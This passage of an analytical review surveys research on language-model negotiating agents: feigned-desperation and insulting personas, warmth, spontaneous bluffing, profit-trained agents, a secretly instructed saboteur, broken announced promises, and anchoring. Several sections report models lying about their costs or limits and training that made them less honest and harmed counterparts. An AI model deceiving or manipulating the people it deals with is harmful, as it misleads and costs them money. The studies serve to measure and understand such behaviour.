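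The cunning persona also looks less risky here than in the ultimatum game. Jeon and colleagues count both failed talks and deals at exactly 50 as draws, so the failure rate can't be higher than the draw rate. Cunning buyers drew 2% of their rounds and cunning sellers 5%, compared with 8% and 9% for buyers and sellers with no persona. The difference between the two studies may come from the game, the models or the prompt. Bianchi and colleagues told their cunning player to humiliate its opponent, while Jeon and colleagues' persona relies on exaggeration and misleading information, which give the other side less reason to walk away.

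GPT-4 may also have been unusually easy to bargain down. NegotiationArena used a version from the GPT-4 Turbo line, and GPT-4 Turbo was one of the two weakest sellers in the later study. It won only 8% of its rounds as seller, with an average price of 43.73, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68%, with an average of 55.05. These averages cover every kind of buyer, so they don't show how much each model conceded to begging, but success against a seller that already concedes nearly everything is weak evidence that a tactic works.

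Neither study covers models released since 2024, so their results shouldn't be applied to current agents without a new test. In TERMS-Bench, friendly wording may have led even recent models to concede slightly too much, but this evidence is indirect because being friendly isn't the same as begging.

### Why would a model give way?

One possible cause is that developers train chat models to help the person who writes to them, and a helpful model should respond generously to a plea from someone in trouble. NegotiationArena may accidentally strengthen this habit because it delivers the counterpart's messages in the part of the input marked as coming from the user. GPT-4 therefore receives a buyer's begging in the same form as a customer's request for help. Presenting the messages as quotations from an opponent would be a simple test of this explanation. Helpfulness doesn't easily explain the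 success of the insults, unless the model was also trying to placate an angry user.

Fairness norms are another possible explanation. People who propose a split in the ultimatum game typically share 40–50% of the money, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, and models that learn from human writing may pick up a similar norm. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models in that game and in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. A proposer who shares only to avoid a refusal should offer less in the dictator game, but only five of the ten models did. Four models were consistently more generous than human proposers.

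Some models give money away when they have no strategic reason to, so asking them for money seems likely to work. But begging often got Player 2 more than half of the $100, which a norm of equal splits can't explain. Fairness could explain it only if the model's idea of fairness included giving a larger share to whoever seems to need it more.

A third possibility is that the target is playing along with a scene. Language models continue text plausibly, and in many stories a tearful plea softens the listener. If so, giving the target a different script should change its behaviour a lot. The results of Jeon and colleagues fit this prediction. The same six models sold for 43.63 on average with an altruistic persona and for 55.96 with a competitive one, a difference of more than half the surplus. In a statistical model the researchers fitted to the prices, the seller's persona also had more influence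 than the buyer's. These results don't rule out the other explanations, since an instruction to be competitive could also suppress helpfulness or fairness.

The target might also believe the story. In the sample game mentioned above, the begging seller faces a buyer instructed to be a "cutthroat negotiator". At the start, the buyer writes privately that the emotional appeal looks like a tactic and should be ignored. The seller comes down from 80 to 50, then pleads that it can't go lower without defaulting on its loans, though its actual minimum is 40. The buyer accepts, and one reason it gives is "Their emotional state suggests this is truly their bottom line."

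By its own account, this buyer took the seller's distress as evidence of the seller's reservation price and did not act out of pity. The begging therefore made the seller's bluff more believable, and the buyer may have paid up to 10 more than necessary. This is a single conversation, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. Still, the example shows why an agent may lose money to an emotional appeal even if it can recognise one.

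### Anger and begging between people

People plead when they haggle, too, though the CraigslistBargain buyer with the sick mother may have invented the hardship for the game.

Bianchi and colleagues cite research on anger among human negotiators by Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), and Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010). They summarize it as showing that anger can be profitable but is very risky. Their cunning player loosely fits this description, since it got large shares in some ultimatum games and nothing in others. But a negotiator who gets angry at an offer signals that it is too low, which can help the other side judge the negotiator's limit. Insulting someone's negotiating skills reveals nothing about that limit and gives a proud counterpart a reason to refuse.

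The 2010 study looked at the longer-term consequences of showing anger, including retaliation, which one-off games between language models leave out.

Begging is also likely to be harder for a person than for a program. A person may find it embarrassing and has to keep the story straight if they meet the seller again. An agent can send the same story to a thousand sellers in an afternoon. If many agents did this, sellers would have good reason to disregard such stories, much as an experienced buyer disregards "this is my lowest price". The gains that researchers measured against GPT-4 in isolated games could therefore shrink as the tactic became common. Sellers might then also ignore buyers who really were in trouble.

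### Agreeable agents and difficult ones

In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) tested a wider range of manners than feigned desperation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo high or low levels of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They put a list of descriptions in each of the ten agents' prompts, telling the highly open agent, for example, that it was imaginative and preferred variety. Each agent played every other agent and a copy of itself, in both starting positions.

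In 1,000 of the 1,500 games, two agents had six rounds to divide $100, and only 64.3% of these games ended in a deal. Agents with low agreeableness and low openness failed most often, but they got the best terms when they did agree. Against a highly agreeable opponent, the disagreeable agent averaged $67 in completed deals when it moved first and $59 when it moved second. The highly agreeable agent didn't come out ahead of any other personality. Yet the more accommodating personalities had the highest average payoffs when failed games counted as zero, because they closed more deals.

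In the other 500 games, the players divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. An apple was worth $1 to the first player and $3 to the second, a crepe was worth the reverse, and a banana was worth $2 to both. Splitting every good evenly gave each player $30, but each got $40 if the first took all the crepes, the second took all the apples and they shared the bananas equally. The deal rate rose to 89.0% in these games, and the disagreeable agent lost most of its advantage over the agreeable one. Pushing for more of everything is less useful when both sides can gain by giving up what they value least.

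Of the 130 games with three goods that reached the last round, 64 ended in a refusal that left both players with nothing. Noh and Chang suggest that the agents may have refused out of spite, as people sometimes do in ultimatum games.

Their results also help separate feigned desperation from an anxious manner. Jeon and colleagues describe their desperate persona as high in neuroticism and low in conscientiousness. In the $100 games, agents with either trait were among those the disagreeable agent exploited most effectively. One plausible reason is that a prompt to fake desperation also gives the model a goal, to pay less, while a prompt that only describes a nervous character does not. The games and prompts differ between the two studies, so this remains a guess. The comparison does suggest that sounding vulnerable isn't enough to win concessions, and an agent whose principal really is in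 a hurry has even more to lose by showing it.

### Warmth and dominance in a large competition

The most extensive evidence on negotiating manner comes from a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) ran all the agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had each agent negotiate with every other. The March 2025 version of the paper covers more than 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair. The other two scenarios, one with a landlord and a tenant and one with a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues and allowed trades that helped both sides.

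GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. One researcher independently rated a subset of the prompts as a check. Warmth in this sense is very different from begging, in which an agent draws attention to its own needs.

Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in all the scenarios. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall and created more value together with their counterparts. But in completed deals, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents claimed less than colder ones, and dominant agents claimed more. MIT Sloan's summary on its website says that agents designed to be warm and kind "consistently outperformed" cold and ruthless ones, but omits warm agents' worse terms in completed deals. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in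 AI negotiations*, notes that aggressive agents could sometimes secure strong terms but more often drove the talks into an impasse.

Counterparts also liked dealing with warm agents more. These counterparts were language models, but Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, in 1,550 negotiations. The people's ratings of their experience correlated moderately with the models' ratings, at 0.54. A firm that wants customers to come back could reasonably accept slightly worse prices to give them a better experience.

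The competition is weaker causal evidence than the persona experiments because the researchers did not assign warmth at random. Participants who wrote warm prompts may also have prepared their agents better in other ways. The main analysis includes only warmth and dominance, so it can't separate the effect of warmth from the effects of that preparation.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jeon and colleagues, whose cooperative and altruistic agents did worst. Different rates of failed talks probably explain much of the difference. In Jeon and colleagues' price game, at most 9% of rounds failed for any persona, so a friendly agent had few extra deals to gain and mostly conceded more. In Noh and Chang's $100 games, more than a third of talks failed, and an agent that avoided failure earned more even on modest terms.

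GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 missed almost none. If the newer models close deals as reliably with other counterparts, warmth can win them hardly any more deals, but a habit of conceding too much would still cost them money in every sale.

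## Do agents bluff without being told to, and are they believed?

Programs learned to mislead in negotiation several years before ChatGPT. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner, with each side having its own private values for the items. Once rewarded for the value of the items they got, some networks showed interest in an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as if making a concession, though nobody had programmed them to do this. But those networks were rewarded for points, and the GPT-4 buyers that begged were told to fake desperation. A general-purpose model given only a role and a price limit might behave more honestly.

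Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this in May 2026, and the models misled their counterparts anyway. The lies did not earn them much.

### Haggling over groceries

The researchers had two copies of the same model haggle over ten cheap goods, including rice, bananas, soap and tinned tuna. For each trial, a program drew the seller's minimum price from one range and the buyer's maximum from another that began where the first ended, so a deal was always possible. For a kilogram of rice, the ranges were $1.20 to $2.10 and $2.10 to $3.00. If the talks failed, the seller could sell on the open market at its minimum, and the buyer could buy there at its maximum.

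In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. In one sale of table salt, the buyer raised its bid to $1.20 in the same round that the seller lowered its ask to $0.95, so they traded at $1.075. If they hadn't traded after six rounds, both sides got nothing.

The agents negotiated under four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B (a small model from Alibaba) each played 80 trials in every condition. Each agent's prompt included its role, its limit and a short persona, such as a market vendor who wants a modest profit. The published prompt contains no instruction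 to mislead anyone.

In one trial between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller's minimum was $1.29. The seller knew the buyer's maximum, but the buyer didn't know the seller's minimum. The seller asked for $1.95, which was 66 cents (51%) above its minimum, and called it a "fair price".

The seller didn't lie when it called the price "fair", because that isn't a claim about its minimum. Whether it misled the buyer depends on the buyer's maximum. If the maximum were $2.61, a price of $1.95 would be exactly halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, and most people would call it fair. At $2.20, the seller would keep nearly three quarters of the surplus. Only the seller knew which of these was closer to the truth.

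Other agents did lie. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a minimum of $1.32 for a loaf of bread said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". Two rounds later it said that it couldn't go below $2.30, and the buyer paid $2.30. The buyer had mentioned that it could get a loaf at the market for under $2.65, almost exactly its true maximum of $2.64. The buyer was more truthful than the seller and got 26% of the surplus. The seller's private note for the last round includes a plan to offer $2.30 to signal that a deal was close, but no plan to lie.

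GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, then judged the transcripts. It scored the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness), and they averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, close to "misleading but technically true". It scored the uninformed agents' credulity on a similar scale, where 2 means that an agent evaluates claims critically and 3 means that it tends to trust them. They averaged between 2.25 and 2.69.

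Miceli-Barone and colleagues write that the agents rarely lied outright. The averages fit this only if nearly every informed agent scored exactly 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.01 as the informed buyer, so it must have scored 0 about as often as it scored 2.

### Knowing more and getting less

In all five models, the informed agent got the smaller share of the surplus, even though it had better information, few scruples and a slightly trusting counterpart.

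| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
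| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

Failed talks hardly matter here, since the deal rate was at least 97.5% in every condition. When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even. It was also close to even for the two Claude models and GPT-5.2 when each side knew only its own limit, though GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B then favoured the seller somewhat. So the large gaps appear when one side knows more than the other, and they run against the side that knows more. (One passage in the paper attributes the prices to the uninformed side's credulity, but this contradicts the paper's own figures.)

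Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to the opening offers. An uninformed seller doesn't know how little the buyer can pay, so it opens near the top of the buyer's possible range. The informed buyer opens more moderately and then concedes towards the seller's high offer.

A sale of bottled water fits this account well. The buyer, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a maximum of $4.88 and knew that the seller's minimum was $3.03. It opened at $3.50, which gave away a quarter of the surplus before the seller had said anything. The seller, which did not know the buyer's maximum, opened at $4.75, 13 cents below it. They settled at $4.10, and the seller got 58% of the surplus.

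The paper prints five conversations between untrained models from the main experiment. In all five, the final price is within ten cents of the midpoint between the two opening offers, and in four it is closer to that midpoint than to the midpoint between the two limits. But five selected conversations are weak evidence, and any two agents that concede at the same pace will meet halfway between their opening offers, whatever their reasons for conceding.

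Another explanation is that an agent that knows both limits can work out the even split and may aim for it from the start, while an uninformed agent can't and simply asks for a lot. Both explanations predict that the informed side opens moderately. A researcher could separate them by scripting the uninformed side's opening offer, making it modest in half of the trials, and checking whether the informed side still ends up behind.

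The conflict with theory is also smaller than it looks. In theory, the informed side can win by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer or by holding out long enough to convince the other side. But in the grocery game, both sides make offers until the last round, and there is no penalty for waiting.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, under a protocol that does allow a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In its shortest game, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. These models can exploit what they know if the rules give them the only offer. When the seller named the price, showing the buyer's maximum to the seller alone raised the seller's average payoff in all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer named the price, the same knowledge left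 the seller's payoff unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. When both sides knew both limits, GPT-5.1 sellers who named the price took 97.3% of the surplus on average.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price, with no messages and no second round. In all four models tested this way, the informed side got a larger share when it knew all values exactly. This supports the opening-offer explanation, because a one-shot auction has no opening offer to drift towards, but it isn't decisive, because the auctions also differ in the number of traders and in how much the uninformed side knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues got results similar to their main ones in preliminary trials of the grocery game with alternating offers, so simultaneous offers are probably not the cause.

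### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.2 was both a contestant and the judge, so the honesty scores it gave might favour its own style of haggling. The two Claude models had the lowest average scores overall, 1.11 and 1.23, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B all averaged about 1.36. A bias towards OpenAI's models wouldn't explain why Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model, did equally well. The ranking could still reflect some other bias in the judge, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings.

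The printed conversations suggest that individual scores are rough. In a sale of bananas, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully gave its minimum as $1.20, then said in the next round that it couldn't quite do $1.40. The judge gave it a 3, the highest honesty score in the printed examples. A seller of salt with a minimum of $0.88 said that $0.95 was the lowest price that would cover its cost, and the judge gave it a 1. Each seller made a false statement, and on a strict reading of the scale both should have scored 0.

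Credulity averaged 2.25 or more when the other side was informed, and between 1.44 and 2.05 when neither side was. This gap makes the scores hard to interpret, because a buyer who knows only the range of the seller's minimum has almost the same information whether or not the seller knows the buyer's maximum. Informed counterparts may have invited trust, for instance by making more moderate offers. The judge's instructions may also have affected the scores, because in the one-sided conditions they stress that one agent knows more than the other.

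A high credulity score also doesn't mean the agent lost money. The water seller that got 58% of the surplus had a credulity score of 3. Its buyer claimed that most stores sold the same water for well under $4, although the buyer's own prompt put the market price at $4.88. The seller was credulous at most in its wording. It didn't dispute the claim, but it refused a price above its minimum, citing overhead costs, and kept asking for more.

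The honesty result is therefore better supported than the credulity result. A judge that makes mistakes in both directions can still get an average roughly right, and all five models were well below 2. The prices don't depend on the judge, and they show no sign that the uninformed agents got worse deals because they believed what they heard.

### Is it deceptive to hide a limit?

People who haggle don't normally announce their limits, and the honesty scale doesn't penalize agents for keeping quiet about theirs. Merely withholding a limit scores 2, the neutral midpoint. The informed agents scored lower, about 1.1, because of what they said.

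The bread sale illustrates a good reason to draw the line there. The buyer knew that the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.35, so its best guess was about $1.78. If the seller had said nothing about its costs, the buyer would have kept that guess and known it was only a guess. The seller's claim that it couldn't go below $2.30 pushed the guess away from the true minimum of $1.32. Unlike silence, which leaves a counterpart aware of what it doesn't know, a false limit replaces a reasonable belief with a worse one.

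Silence can mislead when the counterpart doesn't know there is anything to ask about. In the trials where only the seller was informed, the buyer was given a range for the seller's minimum but wasn't told that the seller knew the buyer's maximum. The buyer therefore had no reason to be suspicious of a price just within its budget. The seller's silence about what it knew comes closer to deception than hiding its own minimum does. The judge didn't score this silence because the scale covers only what an agent says about its own limit.

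Staying silent about a hidden crack in the bicycle frame would be more serious, because the crack affects what the buyer is getting for the money. The grocery game has no hidden defects, so it can't show whether these models would disclose one.

The top of the scale isn't a sensible target for an agent with a principal either. A shopper could fairly complain if their agent revealed a maximum of $2.64 at the start. A principal can reasonably ask for an agent that scores 2 or 3, meaning it declines to give its limit or gives it truthfully while still bargaining.

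Nobody has scored human hagglers on this scale under the same conditions, so we don't know whether 1.1 is low by human standards. The American Bar Association's view that lawyers may posture about their willingness to concede suggests that many professionals would also score below 2. The models may be doing what the people in their training data did, but that is a weak excuse for a firm that has promised honest dealing or whose agent talks to thousands of customers a day.

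### Training an agent for profit

In the second half of their study, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more. At each training step, the model played 64 scenarios 16 times each, and the training made the behaviour in its higher-earning attempts more likely. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and it neither rewarded nor penalised honesty directly. They used two variants of the training algorithm, GRPO and CISPO, and replayed identical scenarios with the trained and untrained models.

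They first trained only the buyer, in the condition where it knew both limits. The price fell by about 0.45 of the surplus with each algorithm, which would be $9 in the bicycle sale. The buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35.

Training only the seller raised the price by 0.35 of the surplus with GRPO and 0.47 with CISPO, while the seller's honesty fell by 0.44 and 0.72, respectively. The deal rate also dropped, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. The CISPO seller got the higher price in completed deals, but its average payoff rose by 0.18, compared with 0.31 for the GRPO seller.

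On average, buyers facing the CISPO seller paid slightly more than their own maximum, equivalent on the bicycle scale to paying $60.50 with a limit of $60. Their average payoff fell from 0.63 of the surplus before the training to just below zero. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rightly call this direct monetary harm to the counterpart, but it also required a buyer that would bid above its own limit, as untrained Qwen3-8B sometimes did. A simple check on the buyer's bids would have prevented those losses, whatever the seller wrote.

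Part of the measured fall in the agents' honesty after training may be the judge's reaction to aggressive prices rather than to more lying. The paper compares two sales of the same bag of salt, one before and one after training. The buyer's maximum was $6.17 in both, and both open with bland remarks about finding a fair deal. Before training, the seller asked for $5.50 and the two traded at $5.84. Afterwards, it asked for $7.00 and they traded at $6.50. The judge's honesty score for the seller fell from 2 to 0, though the seller's opening message had hardly changed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the offers more than in the language.

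The scores of the untrained counterparts support the same conclusion. When the researchers trained only the buyer, the untrained seller's honesty score also fell by about 0.1 in some conditions. The seller may have bluffed more against a tougher buyer, or the buyer's behaviour may have affected how the judge scored the seller. Either way, the drop suggests that an agent's score can change by roughly 0.1 without the agent being trained itself. The trained agents' scores fell by much more, between 0.35 and 0.72.

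Finally, the researchers trained one model to play both sides against itself. It learned to bargain hard in both roles, but much harder as the seller. In the CISPO version, when only the buyer knew both limits, prices rose by about 0.21 of the surplus, the buyer's average payoff fell by 0.22 and the seller's rose by only 0.15. The difference of 0.07 was lost to failed talks, as total welfare, which here is the same as the deal rate, fell from 0.90 to 0.83. The seller's honesty also fell, by 0.24 to 0.43 when neither side knew the other's limit. Self-play therefore made the model less honest and reduced the two sides' combined payoff, which doesn't support a simple trade of honesty for profit.

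In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou found a similar side effect in advertising. When they trained models to win over simulated customers, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A sales pitch is only words, so a model can sell more only by changing what it says, whereas a bargaining agent can also earn more by changing its prices. The advertising result is therefore a clearer example of a reward for profit producing false claims. This difference may also explain why the trained bargaining agents could stay so bland.

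In both experiments, the rewards didn't depend on truthfulness. A developer could subtract points for false statements about an agent's limit, and a program can check those statements when the limit is in the agent's instructions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend such measures but didn't test any.

### When the other side believes a false cost

The most direct evidence that a bluff can change a counterpart's beliefs is a single conversation published by Erdogan and colleagues. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6, and neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered 25. In its private reasoning, the seller worked out that this would give it a profit of 2.6 and decided to push for more. It then told the buyer that 25 was below its cost.

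The buyer then reasoned privately that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and offered 26 as its last price. The seller rejected this too, again claiming that the price was below its cost, and the talks ended with no deal. A deal at 26 would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

The buyer believed the lie and raised its offer, but the negotiation failed, and the seller lost more from the failure than the buyer did. By the last message, the seller could only accept or refuse, so it had nothing left to gain from bluffing. It may have been keeping its answer consistent with its earlier claims, but we can't tell from the conversation. Erdogan and colleagues warn that the example doesn't establish deceptive intent or show that the false claim caused the outcome.

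Counterparts sometimes see through such claims, especially if they have the figures to check them. In a trade where both sides knew each other's values, one copy of GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised that copy's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other copy objected, and they reached a more even deal. In another trade, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial exchange existed. A Gemini model challenged this and secured an exchange with the largest possible total gain.

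### Promises that models did not choose

A bluff can also concern intentions, as when a buyer threatens to walk away. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they have publicly said they will do. They gave nine models the rules of a game, told each one what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked what it would really do. Across six games, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched that average, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B had the lowest at 29.4%.

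In one of the games, three players each have five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and splits equally. If all three promise five tokens and keep their word, each gets 7.5. If one secretly contributes nothing while the other two keep their word, that player gets 10 and the others get 5 each.

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their promises in 83% of the scenarios in this game, while Qwen3-30B kept every promise. A player who always contributes nothing would also break its promise five times in six, because one in six possible announcements was zero. The three models that broke promises therefore appear to have ignored what they announced and maximized their payoff.

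Shi and colleagues also found that models broke their promises 72.9% of the time on average when they could profit by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the profit came at the group's expense. Concern for the others could explain the difference, but so could differences between the games, since the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different ones.

GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking and rated how aware it showed them to be of breaking the promise. For most models, the majority of cases got low ratings, often because the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. Shi and colleagues infer that the models were mainly pursuing payoffs without reflection, not deceiving deliberately. That seems plausible, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed that it was breaking its promise without writing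 about it.

The 56.6% figure is weaker evidence of bluffing than it appears, because the researchers wrote the announcements and the prompt told each model to maximise its outcome in a game that would never be repeated. A model that breaks a promise written for it isn't deceiving anyone in the way the bread seller did. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they made themselves, but an experiment with assigned promises can't show this. The narrower practical lesson for a counterpart in a negotiation is that an agent's statement about what it will do next is weak evidence unless something other than the statement holds the agent to it.

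### Distrust and the final vote

Agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly could learn whose claims to discount. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, with groups of five agents that negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement while appearing to bargain in good faith, so the deception was not spontaneous. After each negotiation, every agent scored how much it trusted the others and carried only those scores into the next one.

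The agents found the saboteur quickly. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers among the four honest agents, they gave it the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But the scores alone didn't lead to significantly more agreements for either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast, the two models studied most closely. Between 47% and 64.5% of games failed, though every game had a deal that all four honest agents could have accepted and passed without the saboteur.

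Adding instructions on how to use the trust scores made a large difference for Grok 4.1 Fast. With one hard bargainer in the group, its agreement rate was 45.5% without trust scores and 68.5% with scores and instructions, under two of the three scoring methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained up to 16 points in that setting and had no significant gain in the other.

Sarker and colleagues tested whether the instructions alone accounted for the higher agreement. They gave agents the same instructions with every trust score fixed at 0.5, or with random scores, and neither version raised agreement significantly. They then gave guided agents the scores that unguided Grok agents had formed, which raised agreement from 35.5% to 66.0% in one comparison. The unguided agents therefore already had the information they needed but weren't acting on it.

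Their reasoning suggests why. Honest agents sometimes predicted that the saboteur would vote no, treated the deal as already lost and voted no themselves. Four votes were enough to pass a deal, so the saboteur couldn't have blocked it alone. Other honest agents trusted the proposer but held out for better terms. The guided Grok agents voted against fewer of the deals that met their own minimum and accepted more offers from proposers they trusted.

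## Does the first offer pull the final price, as it does with people?

When language models haggle, a higher opening price usually goes with a higher final price, as it does among people, but the reason may differ. For instance, a buyer that always meets the seller halfway can pay more after a high opening without misjudging what the goods are worth. Opening offers also seemed to matter more than bluffs in the grocery game, where the better-informed side got the smaller share.

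### How a first number affects people

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65 (described in Orr and Guthrie, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, 2006). They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%.

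The effect also appears in professionals. In another experiment that Orr and Guthrie describe, researchers asked one group of auditors whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies, and asked a second group whether it occurred in more than 200. The first group then estimated 16.5 cases per 1,000, and the second estimated 43.1.

A number from a wheel of fortune has no connection with the United Nations, so any influence it has on estimates about the United Nations is an error. Kahneman later used "anchoring" only for the effect of clearly irrelevant numbers like this one. Most negotiation research also applies the term to opening offers, which may be informative.

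Psychologists have several explanations for the effect. One is that people start from the anchor, adjust until they reach a plausible number, and usually stop too soon. Another is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* gives the example of mechanics who, after hearing a low price for a car, focused on its worn belts and ailing clutch instead of its low mileage and pristine interior.

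Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, found in three experiments that whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that went against the offer, such as the opener's reservation price or alternatives to a deal.

The best overall estimates come from *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), in which Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They measured most effects in standard deviations to allow comparisons between studies with different prices. People who made the first offer did 0.42 standard deviations better than people who responded, and ambitious first offers did 1.14 standard deviations better than moderate ones. The correlation between the first offer and the value of the agreement was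 0.62.

These gains are only for negotiations that ended in a deal. Ambitious openings also led to more failed talks and left recipients less satisfied, with effects of about 0.4 standard deviations each. The advantage of going first varied a lot. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that in most settings it lies between −0.32 and 1.16, so going first sometimes hurts. The effects were smaller when the negotiation involved several issues.

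The 0.62 correlation includes negotiators who chose their own openings, and someone with a good alternative may both open high and hold out for more. The 1.14 comes from experiments in which researchers set the openings, so it shows that the opening itself changed the result. Most of the evidence on language models is correlational, and therefore weaker.

### Correlations between two copies of a model

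Bianchi and colleagues ran 100 price games between two copies of GPT-4 (the November 2023 version). They drew the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40 and the buyer's value from 60 to 80, so a deal was always possible. The rank correlation between the seller's first price and the final price was 0.716. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the games by first price gave the same order as ranking them by final price.

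In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in December 2025 with newer models, again with 100 self-play games per model. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 (main test) | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

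Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not removed the anchoring bias. But their correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.716 for GPT-4, because they first converted each price into a position within the zone of possible agreement, from 0 at the seller's minimum to 1 at the buyer's maximum, whereas the GPT-4 figure appears to use the prices themselves.

This conversion can create a correlation on its own, because the opening price and the final price are both normalised using the same two private limits. Take two games in which the seller opens at 60 and the deal closes at 50. In the first, the limits are 20 and 60, so the normalised opening is 1.0 and the normalised final price is 0.75. In the second, the limits are 40 and 80, so the figures are 0.5 and 0.25. Both normalised figures are lower in the second game, even though the actual prices are the same.

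Normalising the prices can itself create a large correlation. If every seller opened at 60 and every deal closed at 50, whatever the private values, the opening could not explain any difference in the final price. But with limits drawn from the ranges in this experiment, the rank correlation between the normalised prices would still be about 0.88. Real prices vary, which weakens the effect. If the opening and final prices varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 5, the artificial correlation would be roughly 0.35. Some of the correlations of 0.78 and 0.91 must therefore come from the formula, but we can't tell how much without the raw prices. The temperature checks don't address this, since the formula is the same at every temperature.

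The artificial part may be substantial, because Ríos and colleagues found that sellers' openings bunched at 50 and other multiples of 5 even though their costs were spread between 20 and 40. They call this "semantic anchoring" and treat it as a second bias, in which the model picks a familiar number instead of working out a good price. If a seller nearly always opens at 50, differences in its normalised opening come almost entirely from the private values.

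Opening at 50 is also a poor choice for the seller. The average seller in this experiment had a cost of 30 and the average buyer a value of 70, so in the average game, a seller who opens at 50 offers the buyer half the surplus before any haggling starts.

Final prices do seem to stay near the opening prices, which is harder to attribute to the formula. The games lie close to the line where the two prices are equal, so buyers usually won only small discounts. In the artificial example above, with openings at 60 and deals at 50, every game would fall clearly below that line. But if many of the openings in the actual games were about 50, a buyer who accepted one quickly was getting a reasonable deal.

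### Splitting the difference

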